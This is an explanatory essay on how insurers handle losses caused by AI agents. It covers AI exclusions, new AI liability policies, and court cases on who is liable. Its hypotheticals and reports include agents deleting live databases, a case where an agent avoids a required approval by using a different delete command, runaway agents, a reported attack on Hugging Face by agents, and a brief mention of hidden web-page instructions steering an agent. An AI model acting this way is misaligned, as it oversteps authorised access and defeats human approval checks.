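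A loss may be excluded even if a person reviewed the AI's work. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* describes an AI-assisted drawing with an error that contributes to a structural failure. Even if the project's staff checked and approved the drawing, the insurer may argue that the loss arose out of generative AI. The ISO forms also don't limit the exclusion to AI used by the policyholder. If the hotel's plumber had relied on a chatbot to identify the old pipe, the hotel might face the same exclusion even if it used no AI itself.

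The AI must still have some connection to the harm. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, warns that a builder who uses AI for one estimate could lose cover for a later claim on that project. Matt Levin of Trades Coverage, the insurance marketplace whose data Rosanes reports, adds that the AI's work has to contribute to the claim. If the estimate was sound and a worker later falls off a ladder, the exclusion shouldn't apply. A court is unlikely to accept that the estimate led to the fall because it won the builder the job.

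Policyholders have good arguments of their own. The law firm Jones Day points out in *“A-Eye” on Coverage* that courts traditionally require exclusions to be clear and interpret them narrowly in favour of cover. It advises companies to negotiate the removal of the phrase "arising out of" and to ask for an exception for incidental use of AI. The insurer normally also has to prove that an exclusion applies, which could be difficult if nobody kept a record of what the agent did.

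The injured guest may help the hotel avoid the exclusion. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* explains that cover depends heavily on how a claimant describes the claim. The guest wants an insurer to pay, so the guest's lawyer has a reason to sue over the porter and the pipe and leave out the agent. The hotel has the same reason not to mention the agent. A broad exclusion may therefore make it harder to find out how often agents cause injuries.

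### Berkley's absolute exclusion

The insurer W.R. Berkley went much further in 2025 with form PC 51380, an "absolute" AI exclusion for directors' and officers' (D&O), E&O and fiduciary liability policies. These policies cover many of the financial claims that general liability leaves out, so Berkley's form matters more than ISO's to companies that use agents in software or finance.

The law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth quotes the form in full in National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*. The form excludes coverage for claims based on, arising out of or attributable to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by anyone. Its listed examples include inadequate AI policies or training, products and services that incorporate AI, promises made by a chatbot, and statements to investors about AI.

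If the booking company's E&O policy had this exclusion, the company would probably have no cover for the hotels' claim, however anyone explained the deletion. Operator error would fall under the clause on inadequate procedures, a product defect under the clause on products and services, and the agent's autonomous action under the general exclusion for any use of AI. The insurer would pay nothing in all three cases, so it wouldn't have to decide who was at fault. The same exclusion in the company's D&O policy would also leave its directors without cover if shareholders sued them for giving the agent too much access.

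The word "alleged" could also leave a company paying for its own defence. E&O insurers usually cover that cost, but this form can exclude a claim that merely accuses the company of using AI. A company that had used none might have to pay lawyers to prove it.

Berkley's definition of AI covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that affect "physical or virtual environments". This includes agents and seems to include spam filters. Hunton, which advises policyholders, complains that brokers, claims handlers and judges won't understand the definition. It is less obscure than Hunton suggests, because much of the wording closely follows the OECD's definition of an AI system. But the OECD wanted to describe the whole field of AI, so an exclusion that uses the same words removes cover for almost any modern software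 that learns.

Besides Berkley, insurers with wording that restricts cover for AI claims include AIG, Chubb, Great American and QBE, according to the insurance trade magazine Rough Notes. QBE is also the insurer whose head of cyber calls AI a "risk amplifier". An insurer can accept AI risk in its cyber policies and restrict it elsewhere, so it makes more sense to ask how a particular policy treats AI than whether an insurer is for or against covering it.

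### Filing a form and using it

In most US states, insurers must file new policy forms with a regulator before using them. Most figures about AI exclusions come from these public filings. The figures miss many exclusions used by insurers in the *surplus lines* market, which covers unusual risks and is largely exempt from the filing rules.

Filing began a month after ISO published its forms in July 2025. Trades Coverage counted 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by July 31, 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. In *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, Rosanes (2026) reports that monthly filings peaked at 413 in February, and that by April, Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed ISO's forms or their own versions. The evidence doesn't establish the headline's claim, because the 2,369 records are forms that insurers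 may use in particular states, and one record could correspond to thousands of policies or to none.

Regulators have mostly agreed to the exclusions. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* cites The Information's finding that they approved more than 80% of the requests from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers, with the most approvals in Florida, Connecticut and Maryland. Insuraviews found that regulators had approved just over 41% of filings made between January 1 and April 21, 2026, but had refused fewer than 1%. The rest were presumably still pending or needed no formal decision. Regulators therefore approved at least 97% of the filings they decided.

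Under "file-and-use" laws, an insurer can treat a form as approved if the state doesn't reject it in time, so approval doesn't always mean that a regulator examined the form and liked it. Big I describes a filed form as a "back-pocket tool" that an insurer may keep for its riskiest customers or never use at all. AIG, for example, told the Financial Times in November 2025 that it had filed generative AI exclusions but had "no plans to implement them at this time".

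The figures for actual use are much weaker. In 2025 Testudo's co-founder George Lewin-Smith predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt the ISO exclusions immediately, but Testudo sells cover to replace what the exclusions remove. In July 2026 Lam still didn't know how many insurers had adopted them. In *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion*, the law firm Cohen Seglias expects rapid adoption because ISO forms underlie about 82% of US property and casualty policies. But that figure is for ISO's forms in general, and an insurer can use the standard policy without the optional exclusion.

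According to *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*, Gallagher says the exclusions have started to appear in general liability policies. In the same article, Darryl Smith of the law firm Clyde & Co says the 2026 renewals will give the first real indication of how widely insurers intend to use them. Lucas (2026) reported in November, in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, that exclusions were spreading through general liability and E&O policies and that most clients had not checked theirs. This suggests growing use, but there doesn't seem to be a count of the policies that include them.

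Companies may first encounter an AI exclusion in their umbrella or excess insurance, which pays once a claim has used up the main policy. About 40% of the generative AI exclusions in Insuraviews' data applied to this kind of cover. If a hotel has a $1 million main policy with no AI exclusion and $10 million of excess cover with one, it could collect only $1 million on a $4 million injury claim that falls under the exclusion.

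Competition may slow the spread of AI exclusions. McMullin told Carrier Management that aggressive exclusions could make an insurer's policies less attractive, and that some insurers may cover AI for a higher premium.

### Refusals and court rulings

Insuraviews' presenters gave four reasons why state regulators had rejected AI exclusions. Some forms were too broad, while others defined generative AI badly or not at all. Some relieved the insurer of any duty to defend the policyholder, which regulators often consider excessive. Others conflicted with new state AI laws. An insurer can fix most of these problems by rewriting the form, so a rejection may only delay an exclusion.

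No court seems to have ruled on the new exclusions yet. McMullin said in July 2026 that there was no bellwether case, and in December Lyons still described the fights over coverage as "coming". *Beyond Privacy and Regulation*, by SDV, a law firm that represents policyholders, lists the reach of the generative AI exclusion as an open question. McMullin expects D&O and E&O policies to produce some of the first cases.

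Courts sometimes refuse to enforce an exclusion that leaves a policy with almost nothing to cover. Crowell & Moring's *New York District Court Confirms Insurance Coverage Must Mean Something* describes a federal ruling on an excess policy that excluded residential work. The exclusion would have removed cover for all of the policyholder's work, so the court rewrote the policy. The case didn't involve AI, but an agent developer could make a similar argument if its E&O policy contained Berkley's exclusion, because everything it sells incorporates AI. The argument would be especially strong if the developer had described its business honestly when it applied. The booking company's argument would be weaker, because its policy would still cover the loss if an engineer deleted the hotels' tables by hand.

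### Who pays for an excluded loss

An exclusion moves the loss to somebody else. The hotel in the heating example would have to compensate the guest itself, and if it ran out of money, the guest would get less or nothing. Many owners of construction projects assume that a builder's standard ISO policy covers injuries. Gallagher warns that a builder can now appear to meet a contract's insurance requirements and still be exposed, and an injured worker would find out only after the accident.

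CSIS supports its warning about uninsurable activities with the example of Iranian oil exports. These fell sharply when tankers lost their insurance, because nearly all major oil ports refuse uninsured ships. But most companies can use an AI agent without insurance. Some will wait, and Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had slowed their use of AI over fears of errors. Many others will probably use agents uninsured, leaving much of the risk with the people those agents harm.

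Broad exclusions also cause disputes over trivial uses of AI. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, said that such exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" and called for a more nuanced approach (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Even if the wording stays the same, the problem will grow as more employees use AI to write emails and check calculations, because insurers will find some use of AI behind more ordinary accidents. In 2025 Big I cited a Bain report that 95% of US companies were using generative AI.

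An insurer that excludes AI because it has no claims data may never get any. It will hear about some losses when customers ask whether they're covered, but it won't investigate most of them or learn their final cost. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an essay published by the OECD, says that insurers should encourage better risk management instead of excluding AI. It compares AI with the mortgage derivatives of 2008, which insurers covered without being able to assess them. Those insurers lost heavily, so an underwriter could easily see 2008 as a reason to exclude AI.

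The best reply to these objections is that exclusions create demand for insurance priced to cover AI losses. A company is unlikely to pay for AI cover if it thinks its existing policies include it. Once those policies clearly exclude AI losses, specialist insurers can find customers, charge them according to risk and collect the missing data. PYMNTS reports that Munich Re and several start-ups already sell standalone AI liability policies with limits between $2 million and $50 million. In another survey cited by Trout and colleagues, over 90% of business leaders said they wanted insurance tailored to AI, though this doesn't show that they would pay for it.

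Replacement cover isn't available to everyone yet. When ISO dealt with cyber risk in general liability policies, businesses could already buy standalone cyber insurance. Rosanes reports that no *admitted* insurer (one licensed by the state and subject to its rules on forms) sells a replacement for the AI cover these exclusions remove. Testudo designed its policy to fill the gap, but at the time of the announcement it did not plan to insure companies that develop or customise AI systems. Its injury cover also requires someone to have relied on or interacted with an AI output. The guest under the hotel ceiling had done neither, although the hotel could argue that its heating system had.

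Insurers may settle on something between full cover and a blanket exclusion. Insuraviews' presenters expect some policies to restore cover for AI that a company has disclosed to its insurer and can audit. Under such a policy, the booking company could keep its cover for the deletion if it had told its insurer about the coding agent and kept a reliable log of the agent's commands.

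## The case for insuring AI behaviour as a risk of its own

Some insurers now treat the behaviour of an AI system as a risk in itself, as they do fire or theft. To claim under such a policy, a company has to show that its AI did something the policy names, such as acting without approval, and that a loss followed. It doesn't have to find a hacker or a careless employee. Munich Re has sold one form of this cover since 2018, but most of the policies date from 2025 and 2026.

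### Why an agent's action could be a trigger

Armilla (2026) argued, when announcing a joint product with the insurer Chaucer, that errors such as hallucinations and automated decision failures can cause harm even without a breach, intrusion or negligence. The booking deletion fits this description if the operator's precautions were reasonable. The operator's cyber insurer may refuse to pay because nobody broke in, and its E&O insurer may refuse because nobody was negligent. Neither objection would apply to a policy triggered by the agent's action.

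The new trigger would help most with the operator's own losses. The operator has to rebuild the data whoever was at fault, so it only needs a policy that covers the event. But for the hotels' claim, liability insurance pays only what the operator legally owes. If nobody was negligent, the operator may owe the hotels nothing, and its insurer would pay only for the defence.

But the operator may have promised in its contract to keep the hotels' data safe, and it would then owe them compensation even if it took every precaution. Armilla's *Protecting AI Pioneers with Affirmative Insurance* says that technology E&O policies typically exclude liability that a company takes on through an AI indemnity clause. An AI policy that covered such promises would therefore pay for a loss that the operator's existing insurance probably excludes.

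Piers Tuggey, Chaucer's head of cyber, is more concerned that AI exposure "starts to distort coverage lines it was never priced for". Suppose a cyber insurer has 1,000 customers, 200 of which use agents, and the agents' mistakes cost it $2 million a year. If it spreads the cost over everyone, each customer pays $2,000, including the 800 that have no agents. If it sells separate cover for agents, the 200 pay $10,000 each and have a reason to ask whether their agents are worth it.

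Setting that price without past claims is difficult. In *Insurtech Armilla says it can underwrite AI exposure* (Thaler, 2025), Armilla's chief executive, Karthik Ramakrishnan, says the company can instead estimate the probability that a model will fail. Tests can provide that estimate, but the cost of a failure depends on what the operator lets the agent access. If a coding agent wrongly deletes a table once in 10,000 tasks, the deletion is a nuisance when the agent is working on a copy of the data but could be ruinous on the live database.

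### Cover that pays when accuracy falls

Munich Re's aiSure covers sellers of AI models who guarantee their customers a certain level of accuracy. If a model falls short, the seller owes the customers compensation and Munich Re reimburses the seller. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore classes aiSure as contractual liability insurance.

The insurer Mosaic offers up to €15 million of this cover in partnership with Munich Re, according to The Royal Gazette's *Insurer rolls out cover for AI lapses*. Comparing the model's predictions with real outcomes shows whether it has met the accuracy threshold stated in the policy, so nobody has to prove a cyberattack or an outage.

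This works well for models that detect fraud, approve loans or value houses, because they make thousands of similar decisions that someone can later check. It is harder for agents. Suppose a developer promises that its coding agent will complete 97% of data imports correctly, and the agent's true success rate is 98%. Over 100 imports, it would still miss the target by bad luck about one time in seven, but over 2,000 it almost never would.

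The main weakness remains even with a large number of tasks. Zhu identifies it as *basis risk*, the chance that the payment won't match the loss. An accuracy score counts every failure equally, while an operator mostly fears the rare, very expensive one. If 40 of the 2,000 imports fail, the agent has a 98% success rate and the insurer owes nothing, even if one failure wiped out the hotels' reservations. If 100 fail the next quarter, the insurer pays, even if an engineer fixed each error in a minute.

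Dennis Bertram, who runs Mosaic's AI underwriting, is the underwriter who called the technology too much of a black box. That view is compatible with insuring some AI, because an insurer doesn't need to know how a fraud model works if it can count how often the model is right. For a general-purpose agent, there may be no agreed way to count this.

Armilla has sold a smaller version of performance cover. Under its *AI Warranty Term Sheet v3* (2024), the buyer of an AI model could claim if the model missed the performance and fairness measures in Armilla's assessment. The warranty had no deductible, but the buyer first had to give the vendor time to fix the problem and could recover no more than the model's annual cost. A company paying $60,000 a year for a coding agent could have got back at most $60,000, so the warranty was closer to a refund than to insurance against losses such as a deleted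 database.

### Cover for harm to other people

Liability cover starts from harm to someone else. Armilla launched its liability policy in April 2025, and its *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* now advertises limits of up to $25 million per company and $5 million per model. The policy covers claims arising from model errors, harmful outputs, data leaks and "agent mistakes", including incorrect decisions and failures to escalate. A January 2026 announcement by Armilla also listed improper use of tools. The policy seems to cover the hotels' claim over the deletion but not the operator's bill for rebuilding the data, because this kind of cover is for other people's claims and official investigations.

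Armilla's liability cover may also depend on a performance score. In one of its examples, the policy sets a minimum order accuracy for a procurement firm's agent. The agent falls below that minimum and sends clients' orders to the wrong suppliers, and the policy pays the clients' claims. *Protecting AI Pioneers* likewise describes cover for claims arising from "underperforming AI agents". If the policy pays only when an agent scores below its minimum, a 98% reliable agent that made one disastrous deletion might not count as underperforming, and the operator would face the same basis risk as with aiSure. But Armilla has also called the policy "all-risks" cover, which suggests a wider trigger. The company publishes descriptions of the policy rather than its full wording, so a buyer would need to ask before signing what triggers a payout.

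The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers the highest limit of the products compared here, up to $50 million. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would combine insurance with independent audits against its own safety standard, and would cover both vendors and their customers when an agent causes harm. Fortune's examples are a sales agent that exposes customers' personal information and a finance assistant that misquotes tax information. In the booking example, the agent's developer might buy a policy that also protects the operator.

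HSB, an insurer owned by Munich Re, introduced AI liability insurance for small businesses in March 2026. Risk & Insurance's *AI Risk Is Here* (2026) quotes the definition of AI that HSB shares with aiSure: "any statistical model, which produces an output or takes an autonomous action". This clearly includes agents, but it only determines which systems the policy applies to. The insured business's loss must also be of a kind that the policy covers.

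According to Zhu, HSB's policy covers small businesses sued for injury, damage or advertising harm. These are the harms that ISO's exclusions remove from general liability policies. HSB's policy would therefore cover a claim by the guest injured when an agent turned off the hotel's heating, but probably not the hotels' lost reservations. HSB sells it as an add-on to other insurers' policies, subject to regulators' approval, so a business can get it only if its own insurer takes part.

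### Cowbell's "AI Incident"

Cowbell, which sells cyber insurance to small and medium-sized companies, announced a policy in November 2026 under which an agent's action can trigger coverage for both the policyholder's own losses and claims by others. The policy goes on sale on January 1, 2027. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) lists the events that count as an "AI Incident", including an AI tool exceeding its authorised scope, acting without required approval, exposing data, producing inaccurate or unsafe outputs, or failing to stay within established controls.

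Some of these events, such as acting without required approval, can only happen if the company has made a rule. The booking operator let its agent delete data without asking, so it couldn't claim that the agent had skipped a required approval. It could say that the agent exceeded its scope, but that would repeat the dispute over unauthorised access in its cyber policy. It would have a stronger case arguing that a command to delete live reservations was an unsafe output. If the operator had required in writing that an engineer approve every deletion, and the agent had skipped that step, the insurer would have little to dispute.

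The policy can pay to investigate and contain an incident, correct bad outputs and restore operations. It can also reimburse money the company can't recover, and AI usage charges that an agent runs up by repeating a task in a loop. The coverage probably includes rebuilding the hotels' tables, which Armilla's liability policy leaves out.

Bacudo (2026), in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*, gives three of Cowbell's own scenarios:

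- An accounts agent misreads approval statuses and pays some suppliers twice. One supplier then goes into liquidation, so the company can't get all its money back.
- A quoting agent gets into a loop, launches more agents and sends customers wrong prices while the usage charges mount.
- A bookkeeping agent files clients' tax returns using old rates, and the clients sue over the penalties.

The loss caused by the accounts agent is the best argument for a new kind of policy. Nobody stole the money and no client suffered a loss, so both the cyber insurer and the professional liability insurer could refuse to pay. The bookkeeping claim looks like ordinary professional negligence, since nobody at the firm checked the returns, and a professional liability policy without an AI exclusion might already cover it.

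An AI policy must also avoid insuring every bad business decision. The hotel agent that bought three years' supply of linen made an inaccurate forecast, and inaccurate outputs are on Cowbell's list. But Cowbell limits its cover for lost funds to manipulation, unapproved actions and failures of control. If the agent had permission to buy linen in that quantity, the hotel would probably bear the loss.

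Two start-ups offer other arrangements. According to Business Quarter's *Redberry launches liability insurance for AI agents* (2026), Redberry's SAILL policy covers claims arising from the actions, communications or omissions of agents in named deployments, and can contribute to some of the insured company's own losses. Insurance Business reports that Harbor wants to monitor a company's agents, block bad actions and put its own money behind the remaining risk. According to Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026), Harbor launched in October 2026 with $10 million in funding. That is less than half the full limit of one Armilla policy.

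| Product | What triggers payment | Main buyer | Advertised limit | Conditions and likely gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aiSure, through Mosaic | Model misses an agreed accuracy threshold | Sellers of AI models | €15 million | Needs reliable outcome data; one costly error may not move the score |
| Armilla liability | Claim over an AI error or agent mistake | Companies that build or use AI | $25 million per company, $5 million per model | Technical review of each system; may require "underperformance"; no cover for rebuilding the company's own data |
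| AIUC | Harm caused by an agent | Agent vendors and their customers | $50 million | Audit against AIUC's standard |
| HSB | Lawsuit over injury, damage or advertising harm | Small businesses using AI | Not given | Available only through partner insurers; poor fit for lost data |
| Cowbell | An "AI Incident" | Small and medium-sized US companies | Not given | Insurer assesses monitoring, autonomy and governance; some triggers depend on the company's own rules |

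### Dividing a mixed loss

A separate AI policy creates a new boundary for insurers to argue over. If an agent's mistake also exposes personal data, the cyber insurer and the AI insurer can each say the other should pay. The insurer AXA XL published four AI loss scenarios in September 2026 and said each involves different policies, but Hinton points out that it didn't name them.

Chaucer and Armilla tried to settle the question in advance with Vanguard AI, which they launched in February 2026. Chaucer provides the cyber and technology E&O cover, which pays for breaches, ransomware, outages and failures of technology services. Armilla's policy pays for liability caused by an AI model's behaviour, including an agent's actions, when there has been no cyber event. The insured company has $10 million of cyber cover and a separate AI limit of at least $25 million. If one incident involves several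 of these risks, predefined rules allocate the claim "by harm".

Chaucer and Armilla haven't published the rules. The simplest reading of "by harm" is that each policy pays for particular consequences, so nobody has to decide that the agent was, say, 60% responsible for the whole loss. Zhu instead proposes that the insurer first identify the primary cause. Starting with the harm seems easier in a case like PocketOS, where the customer and the database host disagreed about the cause but nobody disputed that the data was gone.

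Suppose the booking agent also copied guests' details to a public folder before deleting the tables. The amounts and the split below are invented to show how allocation by harm might work.

| Consequence | Cost | Policy that might pay |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels' claim for lost bookings | $9 million | Armilla's AI liability |
| Guests' claims over exposed details | $4 million | Chaucer's cyber |
| Rebuilding the tables | $1 million | Chaucer's cyber, if the deletion counts as an outage |

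If the operator had a single $10 million policy that covered everything, it would be $4 million short, ignoring retentions. With a separate AI limit, Armilla would pay $9 million and Chaucer $5 million, which covers the whole loss. The cyber policy would also have $5 million left for a ransomware attack later in the year.

This result depends on several points that the public description leaves open. The hotels could argue that the operator's technology service failed, which Chaucer's E&O cover also pays for. If the rules sent their claim to Chaucer, and its cyber and E&O cover shared the $10 million, the operator would be $4 million short again. The rules would also need to specify whether one exposed guest record turns the whole incident into a cyber event, because Armilla's cover is for losses without one. If Armilla's usual cap of $5 million per model applied, Armilla would pay $5 million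 of the hotels' $9 million claim, leaving the same $4 million gap.

Even so, Zhu calls this kind of structure the clearest public answer to disputes between policies. It works because the two insurers agreed on the rules before selling the cover. When a company buys cyber insurance from one firm and AI insurance from another, the two insurers have no such agreement. Armilla's *Your AI product passed technical due diligence* advises companies to ask whether their policy defines how to determine that AI caused a loss, or whether the insurer decides after a claim.

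### Small limits and shared models

The limits would cover many ordinary accidents, but they are small for a large company. Merck's $1.4 billion NotPetya claim was 28 times AIUC's $50 million maximum. A large bank could use up that maximum if its agent misdirected payments for a day.

Higher limits are difficult to offer partly because many customers depend on the same models, so one model's failure could cause claims from many insurers' customers at once. Leung and colleagues found no product that dealt with this accumulation risk. They consider it the only genuinely new insurability problem among the boundary cases they studied, because better controls at one company can't solve it.

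Most of the specialist firms also depend on other insurers' money. Armilla, AIUC and Testudo are managing general agents, which design and sell policies while other insurers carry the risk. Chaucer, AXIS Capital and Convex back Armilla's liability policy. If those insurers lost confidence after a bad year, Armilla might have no cover to sell, even if its own assessments were sound.

### Definitions, exclusions and unpublished wording

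Other insurers doubt that AI needs its own policy. Chubb's *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* repeats the amplifier argument, calling AI a multiplier of existing risks "rather than a separate niche". Jeff Kulikowski of the insurer Westfield Specialty told Risk & Insurance that his company treats a financial loss caused by AI as a service error when the AI is part of a professional service. A company insured by Westfield that bought a separate AI policy might therefore pay a second premium for cover it largely has, while a company whose E&O policy contains Berkley's exclusion would have much more to gain.

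Cowbell takes both approaches. According to its *AI and Insurance*, the basic wording of its Prime One cyber policy already includes AI-related events, with cover for data restoration and system failure. A customer that bought both policies would need to know which one pays first.

The definitions also differ between insurers. Munich Re's definition, "any statistical model," is broad enough to include a simple sales forecast but may leave out software that follows fixed rules. Agents often use both kinds of software. Suppose the booking agent had run a clean-up script an engineer had written years earlier, and a bug in the script had deleted the wrong tables. One insurer might attribute the loss to the agent's decision to run the script, and another to an ordinary programming error.

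A broad promise can also come with an exclusion that removes cover for the most likely accidents. Armilla's 2024 warranty excluded the use of a model with data that was inaccurate, incomplete or misleading compared with the data used in its tests. This is reasonable because an insurer can't vouch for a model in conditions it never tested. But AI systems often fail because the data is unfamiliar. The booking agent went wrong when old records conflicted with new ones, and the exclusion could have removed cover for that failure.

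Policies that name each agent have a similar weakness. If an engineer at the booking company tries a new agent without telling anyone, that agent won't be on the insurer's list. Leung and colleagues found no product that expressly covered employees' unapproved use of AI, and several that excluded it. They also found little cover for attacks that run up a company's AI bill. That gap is beginning to close, as Cowbell's new policy covers usage charges caused by stolen credentials and runaway agents.

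Insurers publish very little of their policy wording, so it is hard to tell how serious these gaps are. Leung and colleagues compared 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions with 55 AI threats, and generally counted a threat as covered if the insurer's public material named it. AIUC covered 44 of the threats, Armilla 30 and aiSure 12. The researchers warn that a count based on policy wording would be substantially lower. AIUC's lead therefore partly reflects how broadly its product is described, while aiSure has a low count but an unusually precise trigger.

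US filing rules make this worse. Hinton reports that RAND's researchers found no standalone AI policy filed in the admitted market. Cowbell will sell its policy outside that market, through wholesale brokers. A company can therefore read the full text of ISO's AI exclusions, but may have to ask a broker for the wording of the policy meant to replace the lost cover. The state funds that pay a failed insurer's claims also usually don't cover policies sold outside the admitted market.

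### No public record of paid agent claims

None of these insurers appears to have publicly reported paying a claim for an agent's action. The nearest evidence is Bertram's comment to The Royal Gazette that the concept behind aiSure already has claims experience. He didn't say how many claims there were or how large they were, and he was talking about models that miss accuracy targets. Armilla's examples of retailers, lenders and procurement firms are illustrations, and so are Cowbell's three scenarios.

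The lack of reported claims doesn't mean insurers have refused to pay. Settlements are often confidential, liability claims can take years to resolve, Armilla's policy is less than two years old, and no claim can arise under Cowbell's before January 2027. But nobody outside these companies can yet check whether a policy that names "agent mistakes" would pay for a deletion like the one in the booking example.

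## Can anyone show whether the operator, the product or the agent caused the loss?

An insurer that covers a company's own losses can let almost any event trigger coverage, including an agent's bad decision, as Cowbell has done. In a liability claim, the injured party has to find a human or a company to sue and give a legal reason why that defendant should pay, since a company doesn't owe anyone money merely because its software made a choice.

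The agent can't be sued. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) compares AI to an animal in this respect, since someone bitten by a dog sues its owner. Idaho and Utah have passed laws that deny AI legal personhood.

It seems that "autonomous action" can be a category of its own only in cover for a company's own losses. A liability claim usually has to rest on somebody's negligence or defective product, but a company can also owe money because it broke a contract or a statute, even if it was careful and its product worked.

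### "The AI did it" as a defence

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which took effect on January 1, 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted".

The ban changed less than it might appear to. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no defendant who had won with the banned defence, and noted that claimants still have to prove every element of their case. Two business groups objected that courts might refuse to hear any evidence about an AI system's behaviour. The final text addresses this objection by allowing defendants to dispute causation and foreseeability, and to show that somebody else was at fault.

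In the booking example, the operator couldn't defend itself in a California court by arguing that the agent deleted the hotels' tables on its own. It could argue that nobody could have foreseen the deletion, or that the developer should have built in a confirmation step. The argument about foreseeability is close to the banned one, and courts will have to decide how the two differ. It also gets weaker with every widely reported deletion, because an operator that has read about PocketOS would struggle to claim that it couldn't have foreseen another.

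The ban on blaming the agent covers lawsuits over harm, so it probably doesn't affect how an insurer interprets its own policy. An operator could lose the right to blame the agent in court, and its insurer could still refuse to pay because the agent acted autonomously.

Air Canada tried a defence similar to the banned one in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. The airline's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that customers could apply for a bereavement discount after buying a ticket, which the airline's policy didn't allow. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity" and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The California committee's analysis quotes a news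 report that attributes the phrase "separate legal entity" to Air Canada, but it was Rivers's summary of the airline's argument.

Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation, which makes the loss an operator error. But nobody found out why the chatbot gave the wrong answer, and Air Canada didn't explain how it worked. Rivers found a lack of reasonable care mainly because the chatbot contradicted another page of the same website, and customers had no reason to trust one over the other. The airline offered no evidence of testing, so Rivers didn't have to decide whether careful testing would have excused it. The decision doesn't bind any court, and the legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it low-level and its analysis rather superficial.

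### Liability without negligence or a defect

In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's software, which helps employers screen job applicants, discriminated by race, age and disability. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed part of the case to continue (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). According to the law firm Proskauer, the court accepted that Workday could be the employers' "agent" if they had delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting candidates or advancing them to an interview. "Agent" here has its ordinary legal meaning of someone who acts for another, and refers to Workday the company, not its software.

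US discrimination law can make a company liable for a practice that screens out a protected group, even if nobody intended that or was careless. Mobley therefore doesn't need to describe the loss as negligence or a product defect. He still needs a company to hold liable, and the ruling suggests this can be the software's seller as well as the employer that used it. The reasoning depends on discrimination statutes, so the hotels couldn't use it to recover their lost bookings.

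The court is far from deciding what the tools did. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that in June 2026 a judge let claims under California law go ahead because Workday has its headquarters there. In November, Workday asked the court not to let applicants sue as a class and to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim. Workday described itself as a software vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It added that each customer switches on and configures the features. In insurance terms, Workday is arguing that any fault was operator error.

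California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in relies on different legal grounds, public nuisance and unfair competition. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI replied that the state seems to be singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). No court has ruled on the state's allegations. Hundreds of agents acted without instructions to attack anyone, yet the state bases its case entirely on what OpenAI did and failed to do. Insurers may not learn much about coverage from the suit, because California law bars insurance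 for penalties that the attorney general wins under the unfair competition statute.

### Europe's new rule on software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier to treat an agent's action as a product defect. It counts software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. A claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. The directive's preamble says that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes, so a developer would gain little by arguing that it didn't expect what its agent did.

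The hotels couldn't claim under the directive, though. Only individuals can, and it covers destroyed data only if the owner didn't use the data professionally. The guest who was hurt when an agent turned off a hotel's heating could claim. So could someone whose personal agent deleted the family photographs, but not a business that lost its files because the same agent made the same mistake.

### What an investigator would examine

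An investigator would start with six kinds of evidence to find out what caused the booking deletion. The findings in the table are invented, but each would support one of the three labels.

| Evidence | Finding that supports operator error | Finding that supports product defect | Finding that supports autonomous action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The repair needed only a copy of the data, but the operator gave access to the live database | The product couldn't allow edits without also allowing deletions | The access suited the job |
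| Instructions | The engineer told the agent to get the import working whatever it took | The developer's built-in instructions told the agent never to leave a task unfinished | The engineer told the agent to keep the old records |
| Tool-call log (the list of commands the agent ran) | The agent had deleted smaller tables before, and nobody followed it up | The delete command removed more tables than the agent had named | The agent listed safer options and chose deletion |
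| Approval records | The engineer had turned approvals off | The approval screen called the deletion "clean-up" | The usual delete command needed approval, so the agent used another one |
| Model version | The operator switched to a new version without testing it | The developer changed the model without telling its customers | The operator had tested this version |
| Reruns of the task | The agent deletes tables only with the operator's settings | The agent often deletes tables with its standard settings | The agent rarely deletes tables with any settings |

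The log may also show a cause that fits none of the three labels. If the agent read a web page containing hidden instructions to delete the tables, an attacker caused the loss. Trout and colleagues warn that the page might change or disappear before anyone looks for it.

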